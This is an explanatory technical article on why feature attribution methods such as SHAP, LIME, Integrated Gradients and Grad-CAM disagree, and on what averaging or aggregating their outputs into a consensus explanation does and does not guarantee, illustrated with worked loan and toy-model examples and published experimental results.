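# Combining disagreeing feature attribution methods into one consensus explanation

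## What is being combined, and how much do the methods disagree?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input and returns a score for each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a column in a table. The score measures how much the feature contributed to the prediction, and usually whether it raised or lowered it. Banks, hospitals and researchers use these scores to inspect models too large to read directly, for example to find out whether a loan refusal was based on the applicant's debts or on something the bank should not consider.

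Researchers have proposed dozens of feature attribution methods, and two of them applied to the same prediction often return different lists of important features. A user can choose one method and defend the choice. Several papers instead propose running multiple methods and merging their outputs into one consensus explanation. Whether the merged explanation is useful depends on what is combined and how much the methods disagree.

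### One prediction, worked by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a formula: twice the income, minus three times the debt, plus the years in the current job, with income and debt in tens of thousands. One applicant has an income of 5, a debt of 2 and one year in the job, and so scores 5. The bank's average applicant scores 11.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 5 | 2 | 1 |
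| Average applicant | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Change in score per unit (slope) | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with zeros | 10 | −6 | 1 |
| Contribution compared with the average applicant | 2 | −3 | −5 |

The last two rows differ only in their baseline, the reference input that stands for a feature being absent. Compared with an applicant who has zero for every feature, income matters most, and the contributions add up to the score of 5. Compared with the average applicant, the short time in the job matters most, and the contributions add up to −6, the difference between 5 and the average applicant's score of 11. Judged by the slopes alone, debt matters most. The arithmetic is correct in every row. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common baselines: all zeros, the population mean, draws from the training data, or something suited to the medium, such as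 a blurred copy of an image.

### The methods that recur

Gradient saliency takes the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature at the input, and normally drops the sign. On the loan model it gives 2, 3 and 1. Gradient times input multiplies each signed slope by the feature's value, giving 10, −6 and 1.

Integrated Gradients starts from a chosen baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the input $x$, averages the slope along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

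$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. On the loan model the slope is constant, so the method reproduces one of the two contribution rows, depending on the baseline.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's output, and averages these changes over every possible order. A model cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in missing features, usually with values from other data points. The common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the average from a sample of feature subsets.

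LIME generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores. These may be on a different scale from SHAP's. In the experiments of *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), SHAP values are in units of probability and LIME coefficients are per standard deviation of the training data, so anyone averaging the two has to rescale them first.

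Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation come from work on image networks. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a late layer, which are coarse grids showing where in the image the network detected some pattern. It weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values, which gives a blurry heat map. Like gradient saliency, guided backpropagation sends the slope of the class score back through the network to the pixels, but it discards negative signals at every rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input). Its pictures are much sharper than Grad-CAM's.

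### What would make one attribution better than another

Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model does, which is separate from plausibility, or how convincing the attribution looks to a person. The usual way to measure faithfulness is a removal test, which alters the highest-scoring features and measures how much the model's output changes. For example, *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (Xu, Anguita and colleagues, 2026) divides each image into square patches, replaces the 20 top-ranked patches with an average value from the dataset or the image's class, and records how far classification performance falls. A big fall counts in favour of the attribution. The test is convenient but imperfect, because an image with blank squares is unlike the images the model was trained on, and some of the fall may come from that difference.

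Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. On its own it is weak evidence that an attribution is good, because a heat map that always highlighted the centre of the image would be perfectly stable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 methods on eight image networks, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found that attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers of a transformer, gave consistently stable explanations that located the object poorly.

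The same benchmark suggests that it is hard to pick the single best method instead of combining several. Rankings of methods on convolutional networks, the older design for image models, did not reliably carry over to transformers, so users can't assume that the method that did best on another model will do best on theirs. One widely used faithfulness score also barely distinguished between the methods.

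### How far apart the methods are

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) named the phenomenon and introduced a set of measures that later studies have kept using. The research began with interviews of 25 data scientists at American technology and finance firms. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, 21 had often run into disagreement, and 24 thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at the top features, their order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

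The measures are based on those answers and don't use the sizes of the scores. Four of them compare only the top $k$ features of two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of the $k$ features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both, sign agreement only if it has the same direction in both, and signed rank agreement only if both position and direction match. The other two measures can be used on any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, so two random orderings score about 0.5.

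Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, a variant of the plain gradient described below. Two of the datasets were tables: COMPAS, with seven features describing 4,937 criminal defendants, and German Credit, with twenty features describing 1,000 loan applicants. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees on these tables, though only the first two models have usable gradients. They also trained a recurrent network to sort news text by topic, and used a pretrained ResNet-18 for images.

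On the COMPAS neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but it compared the top $k = 5$ of only seven features, so any two lists had to share at least three. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit and stronger still on text, where rank agreement and signed rank agreement over the top 11 words fell below 0.1 for most pairs.

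The highest and lowest agreement both occurred on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Sarpong and Commey say the study found a median rank correlation below 0.5, but the 2022 text gives no such median, and a single figure would hide most of this variation.

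On the tabular data, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad consistently agreed, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but pairs drawn across the two groups disagreed strongly. The loan table has the same split, with slopes in one row and contributions in the others. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. With only seven features on COMPAS, they could also compute SHAP exactly from all 128 subsets.

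A separate survey asked 25 people, about half of them from universities, to compare pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. In 68% of responses, they judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed. If anything, this figure understates the disagreement, because the study's appendix says the researchers chose for each pair the defendant on whom the two methods correlated best. When participants had to choose, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0% of those that involved it, often because of a method's reputation or because the result matched their intuition. Fourteen said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used their own rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The paper's often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners relied on arbitrary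 heuristics or did not know what to do therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. One participant, asked which of two clashing explanations to trust, said they would combine both.

Later studies of newer models also found disagreement. *Explainable News Summarization* (Aswani and Shetty, 2024) compared four methods on two summarisation models with 500 articles each, and found average rank correlations between 0.10 and 0.64 on the dataset of shorter articles. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on a transformer that sorts medical abstracts by type of disease. It measured the overlap between each method's top 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number that appear in either.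 The mean over all pairs was 0.27, or eight or nine shared tokens if each list holds 20.

Agreement in that study was highest for an abstract about a melanoma (0.33) and lowest for one in the catch-all category of general conditions (0.17), where the model was also least accurate overall. The researchers conclude that explanations agree more when the model is more certain. They compared the methods on only five abstracts, one per category. This sample is large enough to show that the disagreement persists, but far too small to establish what it varies with.

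### Three different things to average

The literature uses words like "ensemble" and "aggregation" for three operations that have little in common beyond the arithmetic.

One is to repeat a single method, or run slight variants of it, and average the results. SmoothGrad is the standard case. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, takes the gradient at each noisy copy, and averages:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_n)}{\partial x}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

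The experiments in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) use 20 noisy copies of the input, and Krishna and colleagues used between 200 and 1,500. The target quantity, meaning what the method is defined to compute, stays fixed as the average slope in a small neighbourhood of the input. Each copy gives a rough estimate of it, and the random error of the average over $N$ copies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Averaging LIME or KernelSHAP over several random seeds works the same way. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses this kind of repetition as a baseline, comparing each explainer with itself across every pair of seeds and judging all other changes against the result.

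Another is to apply one method to several models. Two networks trained on the same data with different random seeds can be equally accurate but have different explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining can change which feature SHAP ranks first, and that 68% of 77 public datasets show this instability. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed, and found that explanations of groups of networks resembled one another much more than explanations of single networks did. The average describes a family of models, though, and someone refused a loan by one network may reasonably want to know about that network.

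Proposals for a consensus explanation use the remaining operation, which is to apply several methods to one model. The average may then mix different target quantities, as it would if someone averaged the slope row of the loan table with a contribution row. Adding noisy copies brings an average closer to a fixed number, but adding a sixth or seventh method only changes the mixture.

Evidence about one of these operations is therefore weak evidence about the others. SmoothGrad's average is less noisy than a single gradient because it averages repeated samples. That is no reason to expect the mean of SHAP and Grad-CAM to describe a model more accurately than SHAP alone. Likewise, finding that explanations become stable across a thousand retrained networks does not show which of two methods describes any one of those networks correctly.

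### The families of proposals

The simplest way to combine several methods is to rescale each method's scores to a common range and take the equal-weight mean. A second family uses a weighted mean. *WISCA* (2025), for tabular data, applies a correction factor that reduces an attribution's influence as uncertainty rises. AGREE, a 2023 framework that Aswani and Shetty describe, assigns confidence scores according to how well explanations align across neighbouring inputs. Rank aggregation discards the sizes of the scores, so differences in units don't matter, and merges the rankings with rules that mostly come from voting theory. Xu and colleagues test four such rules against a simple average.

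The last family reports only the agreement set, the features on which all or most methods agree, rather than a complete list. The size of this set varies by case. All five methods that Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues ran on the melanoma abstract picked out the word "metastatic". On the abstract from the general category, no token appeared in all five lists, so the agreement set was empty.

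## What does averaging several attributions guarantee?

Plain averaging is the simplest of these proposals. In *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, Rieger and Hansen (2019) argued that averaging the heat maps of several methods reduces error, for the same reason that averaging the predictions of several models does. Their proof is short and correct, but it guarantees only that the average has less error than a typical method in the group, and a typical method may be poor.

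### The proof

Rieger and Hansen suppose that each input has a true explanation, which nobody can observe, so that they can define an error. Let $T$ be the true attribution for one input, $E_1, \dots, E_J$ the attributions from $J$ methods, all on the same scale, and $\bar E$ their equal-weight mean. The error of method $j$ is the squared distance $\|E_j - T\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared differences across features.

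To bring the average into this expression, split the gap between a method and the truth into two parts:

$$E_j - T = (E_j - \bar E) + (\bar E - T)$$

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

$$\|E_j - T\|^2 = \|E_j - \bar E\|^2 + \|\bar E - T\|^2 + 2\,(E_j - \bar E)\cdot(\bar E - T)$$

Now take the mean over the $J$ methods. The second term does not depend on the method, so it stays as it is. The third vanishes, because the deviations $E_j - \bar E$ always add up to zero. This leaves

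$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - T\|^2}_{\text{mean error of the methods}} = \underbrace{\|\bar E - T\|^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\|E_j - \bar E\|^2}_{\text{spread among the methods}}$$

The spread cannot be negative, so the error of the average is never larger than the mean error of the methods. The two are equal only when all the methods return the same attribution. Rieger and Hansen average both sides over many images, which does not affect the argument. They interpret the spread as uncertainty about the explanation.

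The identity is much older than feature attribution. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) introduced it in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* for groups of neural networks that predict a number, where a researcher can eventually measure the truth, such as tomorrow's temperature. Rieger and Hansen replaced this measurable truth with a hypothetical explanation.

### Three features, worked by hand

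Suppose a prediction depends on three features, with true shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and three methods each give the features scores that also add up to one.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Method A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Method B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Method C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Average of A and C | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.185 |
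| Average of A and B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of A, B and C | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.087 |

Methods A and C have a mean error of 0.40. The average of their attributions has an error of 0.185, and the spread between the two methods is 0.215. These add up to the mean error, as the proof requires. The average's error is less than half the mean error, but about nine times that of method A alone. Method A also ranks the three features correctly, while the average ranks the least important one first.

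Method A gives the first feature 0.1 too much and the second 0.1 too little, and method B does the reverse, so their average is exactly right. Adding method C raises the error of the average from 0 to 0.087. The proof still holds, because 0.087 is below the three methods' mean error of 0.273.

For two methods, a short calculation shows when averaging beats the better one. Let $a$ and $c$ be the methods' gaps from the truth. The average's squared error is

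$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\|a\|^2 + \|c\|^2\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\cdot c$$

If the two gaps point in unrelated directions, the product $a \cdot c$ is zero. The average then beats the better method only if the worse method's squared error is less than three times the better one's. C's error is 39 times A's, so a slight tendency to err in opposite directions could not make the average better than A. Averaging works best when the methods are about equally good and make different mistakes.

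*Diversity Creation Methods* (Brown, Wyatt and colleagues, 2004), a survey of ensembles in general, explains that one member may be more accurate than the combination, but someone who cannot identify that member can only pick at random, and on average the combination beats a random pick. Averaging therefore benefits a user who knows nothing about the methods' quality, but this argument gives much less support for averaging when there is evidence that one method is better.

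### Errors that averaging keeps

The proof doesn't require the methods' mistakes to differ. Suppose two methods return (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) for the same prediction. Both give the third feature 0.3 when its true share is 0.1, and so does their average. Their squared errors are 0.06 and 0.08, and the average's is 0.065, only slightly below their mean of 0.07. Adding ten more methods that also give the third feature 0.3 would leave its average at 0.3.

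Brown and colleagues give the general formula for a group of $M$ predictors whose outputs vary at random, for example with the starting weights of a network:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)\text{covariance}$$

Bias is the attributions' average systematic error, variance is how much each one fluctuates, and covariance is how much they fluctuate together. Only the variance term is certain to shrink as more attributions are averaged. Averaging a very large number still leaves all of the bias and nearly all of the covariance.

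Attribution methods are likely to share errors because many of them use the same gradients. Once a feature has pushed the model's output to its ceiling, small changes to that feature barely affect the output, so its gradient is close to zero. Gradient saliency and gradient times input then score the feature near zero, as does SmoothGrad if its noise is small, and averaging the three cannot recover the feature's contribution. Integrated Gradients may recover it, because it also uses gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

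### Any vector can play the truth

The derivation used no property of $T$, so the identity would hold even if $T$ were three random numbers. If we replace the truth in the worked example with (0, 0, 1), which gives the third feature all the credit, method A has an error of 1.34 and method C an error of 0.06, so the mean error is 0.70. The error of their average is 0.485 and the spread is still 0.215, and the two again add up to the mean. Brown and colleagues point out that the identity follows from squaring the error and taking a weighted mean, whatever the target value.

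The proof shows that the average is closer than the typical member to every possible target. But the typical member may be very far from most targets, so the average may be too. The proof therefore can't show that a single true explanation exists, or that the average is near it. Xu and colleagues concede that it isn't even known whether the explanations come from an underlying ground truth.

In the loan example, the slopes and the contributions compared with the average applicant are both exact answers. If the slopes are the truth, the method that computes them has no error, and averaging it with anything different adds error. The same holds for the other method if the contributions are the truth. In both cases, the average still has a lower error than the mean error of the two methods, as it must.

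### Rescaling, AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

Turning the proof into a procedure requires a common scale. Rieger and Hansen divide each heat map by its total, so that the scores of all pixels add up to one, and then take the mean for each pixel. They call the result AGG-Mean:

$$E_{\text{AGG-Mean}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} E_j$$

The justification for equal weights is the assumption that all the methods estimate the truth equally well. In the worked example, that assumption fails for A and C.

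Dividing scores by their total works when they are all positive, and Rieger and Hansen kept only the positive evidence when working with photographs. With signed scores, this division can badly distort the explanation. The loan applicant's contributions compared with the average applicant were 2, −3 and −5, which total −6. Dividing by −6 gives −0.33, 0.5 and 0.83, so every sign flips and the short time in the job appears to be the applicant's greatest strength. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values, here 10, preserves the signs.

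Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, tested several other rescalings and warn that subtracting a method's mean or median score can also change signs. They add that scores of equal size and opposite sign cancel in an average, so a feature on which the methods completely disagree looks unimportant. Mahlau and Nolde (2022), in *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, found that without rescaling, the method with the largest raw numbers dominated the average. Stretching every map to the range from 0 to 1 helped, but it gave extra influence to methods such as Grad-CAM that score large areas highly. It was the best rescaling they tried on one removal test, but others were better on another.

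So part of what a user sees in an averaged explanation comes from the choice of scale. In the credit-risk models studied in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but LIME's first-ranked feature came eleventh under SHAP. The paper concludes that averaging two such rankings yields "an artefact of the normalisation" and not a consensus.

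Rieger and Hansen's other formula, AGG-Var, also uses the disagreement between methods. It divides each score by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the methods' scores at that pixel, plus a constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by numbers close to zero:

$$E_{\text{AGG-Var}} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{E_j}{\sigma(E_1,\dots,E_J) + \epsilon}$$

Pixels on which the methods disagree lose importance relative to the others. The rule assumes that disagreement is a sign of error, which the proof does not establish. The proof also doesn't cover AGG-Var, because AGG-Var's output is no longer a mean of the methods' attributions.

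The constant in AGG-Var can change which feature ranks first. Rieger and Hansen tried one, ten and a hundred times the average standard deviation over the dataset, and settled on ten. With that value, typical disagreement lowers a pixel's score by only 9% compared with full agreement, and three times the typical disagreement lowers it by 23%. If we treat the three features as the whole dataset and rescale the result to add up to one, AGG-Var on methods A and C gives about (0.40, 0.16, 0.44), close to the plain average of (0.40, 0.15, 0.45). With the constant set to zero, it gives (0.24, 0.53, 0.23), and the second feature ranks first only because A and C gave it similar scores.

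### Why a removal test is a separate matter

Rieger and Hansen could not measure the squared error, since nobody has the true explanation, so they used removal tests. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often cite the 1994 identity to explain why all ensembles work, when it applies only to squared error and an averaged output. The score on a removal test depends on the order in which the test removes the features and is not a squared error, so the identity does not apply to it.

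Averaging attributions can bring them closer to the true shares and still make them do worse on a removal test. Suppose the true shares of three features are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and removing a feature lowers the model's output by its share. One method returns (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and another returns (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Each has a squared error of 0.215. Their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), has a lower error of 0.135, as guaranteed. The test removes the top-ranked feature, and a larger drop in output is better. Removing the feature that either method ranks first lowers the output by 0.45. The average ranks the third feature first, though both methods ranked it second, and removing it lowers the output by only 0.1.

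The guarantee also holds for some measures that researchers can compute. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, proved a version for every quality measure that squares the gap between a linear function of the attribution and a target. One such measure is infidelity. It multiplies each perturbed feature's score by the size of that feature's change, adds up the results to predict how much the output will change, and squares the gap between this prediction and the observed change. The target is the model's observed change, so the measure doesn't depend on a hypothetical true attribution. The average's infidelity therefore can't exceed the mean infidelity of the methods, though it can exceed that of the best one.

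Measures of faithfulness also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares infidelity with two removal-based criteria, comprehensiveness (the fall in output when the top features are removed) and sufficiency (the fall when only those features remain). The criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A better removal score is therefore some evidence that an attribution reflects the model, but weak evidence that it has moved closer to a true vector.

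### What the 2019 experiments found

Rieger and Hansen's main test used five pretrained networks and photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Each photograph was divided into about 300 segments that followed its visible contours. The test replaced the segments with an uninformative value, starting with those given the highest attribution, and measured how early the network's output fell. An earlier fall gave a higher, better score. The aggregates combined gradient saliency, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The second column of the table below gives the mean of those five methods' published scores.

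| Network | Mean of the five methods | Best single method | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 76.5 | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| ResNet101 | 76.9 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet50 | 77.9 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG19 | 83.1 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 73.8 | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

AGG-Mean beat the mean of its members by roughly 3 to 4 points on every network. It beat the best single method by 3.3 points on ResNet101 but by only half a point on VGG19, and it tied with the best single method on ResNet50, so the paper's claim that both aggregates scored higher than every single method on all five networks is slightly too strong. AGG-Var was never more than half a point ahead of AGG-Mean, as one would expect with such a large constant.

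These results are better than the proof guarantees, and the best single method changed from network to network, which is a fair argument for averaging when the user cannot run the test. An appendix also reports, as confirmation of the theory, that on ResNet101 the average of any two methods scored better than the mean of their two scores. But the theory does not cover removal scores, so this is a separate finding about these methods and this network.

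The gains mostly disappeared on simpler images. Rieger and Hansen tested MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) with Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of 10 to 780 pixels and measures the correlation between the fall in output and the summed scores of the removed pixels. They used 1,000 images and 100 random sets for each size. Both aggregates beat the single methods on FashionMNIST, but guided backpropagation did about as well as AGG-Mean on MNIST. Rieger and Hansen suspect that simple tasks leave less uncertainty about the explanation for averaging to remove. They also note that the test is less reliable on MNIST, where setting a pixel to black is itself informative.

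A further comparison measured how well the heat maps matched the regions that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. This measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, but the results show that including weaker methods can make an average worse. On ResNet101, the average of SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the two best single methods, had a similarity of 0.69 to the human markings, against 0.63 for the average of all five methods (AGG-Mean). The pair also beat AGG-Mean on the other two networks, by 0.04 and 0.01.

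Rieger and Hansen reused their proof in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), which concerns deliberate manipulation of heat maps.

### Against the best single method, later tests are less kind

Mahlau and Nolde averaged seven methods on a ResNet18 and tested the result on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The insertion test added the most important pixels to an image of random noise, and the average beat every individual method. The deletion test removed those pixels from the original image, and the average came close to the best method. They then built up the group one method at a time, starting with the best. On the insertion test, adding the fourth, fifth and seventh methods each lowered the score, and on the deletion test the best group contained only two methods. They still recommend using every available method, because the losses were small and finding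 the best subset is tedious.

AGG-Var, with its settings tuned on ImageNet, scored slightly better than the plain average on the ImageNet insertion test (0.3819 against 0.3808), but the two were almost equal on a dataset of traffic signs (0.6739 against 0.6740).

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues combined twelve methods, also on a ResNet18, and compared the combinations with the mean score of their member methods on five kinds of measure. Plain averages of the maps did far better on faithfulness, with an error score of 0.023 against 0.051, and also better on stability. They did worse on sparseness, which rewards explanations that concentrate on few features, because blending twelve maps spreads out the scores. On every kind of measure, at least one single method beat all the combinations, though not the same method each time. The researchers see the main benefit of combining as satisfactory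 performance on every measure at once.

The most recent comparison is even less favourable to averaging. On Xu and colleagues' patch-removal test, where lower scores are better, the plain average of ten methods scored 0.37 on ImageNet, against 0.34 for the best single method, and 0.57 against 0.52 on images of skin lesions.

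## What question does an averaged explanation answer?

Rieger and Hansen's proof assumes that every method estimates the same true attribution. But attribution methods often estimate different quantities, so two methods can disagree even when both are exactly right. Whether their average means anything depends on what each method computes and how the user processes the scores before averaging.

### Three correct attributions and their average

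For example, the model $f = 3a + b$ outputs 7 for the input $a = 1$, $b = 4$. In the training data, $a$ has a mean of 0 and $b$ has a mean of 4, so this input's value of $b$ is average.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Scores add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | nothing in particular |
| Contribution compared with (0, 0) | 3 | 4 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| Contribution compared with the mean, (0, 4) | 3 | 0 | 7 − 4 = 3 |
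| Average of the two contribution rows | 3 | 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Average of all three, after rescaling | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1, by construction |

Feature $b$ ranks second by the gradient, ranks first with a zero baseline, and is irrelevant with the mean as the baseline, and all three results are correct.

The average of the two contribution rows compares the input with a baseline picked at random from the two, each equally likely. The model outputs 0 at one baseline and 4 at the other, which is 2 on average. The averaged scores (3, 2) add up to 5, the actual output minus that average.

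Adding the gradient removes this meaning. A slope is an amount of output per unit of a feature, while a contribution is an amount of output, so the rows need rescaling first. Dividing each row by its total gives (0.75, 0.25), (0.43, 0.57) and (1, 0), with a mean of about (0.73, 0.27). These averages are not shares of any output difference common to the three methods. They also depend on the units. If $b$ is a length, switching from centimetres to metres changes its slope to 100 and leaves both contributions the same. The mean is then about (0.49, 0.51), which puts $b$ first, although the model's behaviour and the input haven't changed.

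### Four groups of methods and five choices

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) sorts the common methods for neural networks into four groups by what their scores measure.

| Group | Examples | What a score measures | Scores for $3a + b$ at (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | gradient saliency, SmoothGrad | slope of the output near the input | (3, 1) |
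| Fixed reference | gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation | contribution compared with a baseline built into the method, often zero | (3, 4) |
| Chosen reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | contribution compared with a baseline the user picks | (3, 4) or (3, 0) |
| Shapley | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | contribution compared with the average prediction | (3, 0) |

Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT both distribute the output backwards through the network, one layer at a time. DeepLIFT does this relative to a baseline, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's attributions over many baselines drawn from the data.

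Sarpong and Commey trace the differences to five choices that users rarely see:

- the value function, which fixes what the model is taken to output when some features are absent
- the reference, or baseline
- the path from the baseline to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which fixes the altered inputs that count as nearby
- the conservation rule, which fixes the quantity that a layer-by-layer method passes back

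Changing the baseline or the way a method fills in absent features can change the scores. For $f = x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because the input differs from the second baseline only in $x_2$. SHAP's scores depend on whether absent features take values from the whole dataset or only from cases that resemble the input on the features still present. These two value functions generally agree only when the features are independent.

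Koenen and Wright think that baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. They trained networks on simulated tabular data with known feature effects, then correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test inputs. When they standardised the numerical features and gave each category its own column, the chosen-reference and Shapley methods closely tracked the true effects, as did gradient times input when the effects were linear, but the sensitivity methods did not.

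A correlation ignores constant shifts, so methods that agree this well overall can still disagree on a single prediction. In the small example, the score for $b$ is its value under a zero baseline and its value minus 4 under the mean baseline. Over many inputs the two sets of scores correlate at exactly 1, yet at $b = 4$ one method ranks the feature first and the other ranks it last. The simulations had no interactions or correlated features, though, and used only plain fully connected networks, so they can't show how much disagreement comes from other sources.

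Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, studied the sources that those simulations left out. One example contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_1$ averages zero and $X_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. At $X_1 = X_2 = 1$, a method that measures $X_1$ on its own assigns it 0, because its effect cancels over the two values of $X_2$, while a method that removes $X_1$ from the complete input assigns it 3.

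The average, 1.5, happens to equal the Shapley value, which splits an interaction between two features equally. The two would differ for an interaction among three features, where the Shapley value gives each feature a third and the average gives each a half. Instead of averaging, Herbinger and colleagues divide the data into regions in which the methods agree. Among inputs with $X_2 = 1$, both methods give $X_1$ a score of 3, but that score is relative to those inputs only.

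### Averages that keep a meaning

Shapley values have a property that makes some averages easy to interpret. A Shapley value starts from a game, which is a table of what the model outputs for every set of present features, and it is linear in that table:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i(p\,u + q\,w) = p\,\mathrm{Sh}_i(u) + q\,\mathrm{Sh}_i(w)$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are two games, $p$ and $q$ are any two numbers, and $\mathrm{Sh}_i$ is the Shapley value of feature $i$. The equation holds because the Shapley formula is a weighted sum of differences between entries in the table, with weights that don't depend on the entries. The average of two Shapley attributions is therefore the Shapley attribution of the averaged game. The small example has these games:

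| Features present | Output, baseline (0, 0) | Output, baseline (0, 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| $a$ | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| $b$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In the last column, $a$ adds 3 whether it arrives first or second, and $b$ adds 2. This gives (3, 2) again.

Averaging Integrated Gradients scores over baselines drawn from the data also gives an established method, expected gradients, which Sarpong and Commey list as GradientSHAP. Its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over those baselines. So some plain averages are already standard attribution methods with a known target quantity.

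The general rule concerns methods whose scores add up to a difference in output. If method $k$ splits $f(x) - b_k$, where $b_k$ is the output at its baseline, and the weights $w_k$ add up to one, then

$$\text{the weighted average splits } \; f(x) - \sum_k w_k b_k$$

When the methods differ only in their baselines, the average is the same method applied to a mixture of baselines. When they use different rules to divide the change in output from the baseline among the features, the average still has a meaningful total, but its division is a compromise between the rules. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (⅔, ⅓) because the output depends more steeply on $x_1$. The Shapley value gives (½, ½) because neither feature changes the output without the other. Their average, (7/12, 5/12), correctly sums to 1, but neither rule produces it.

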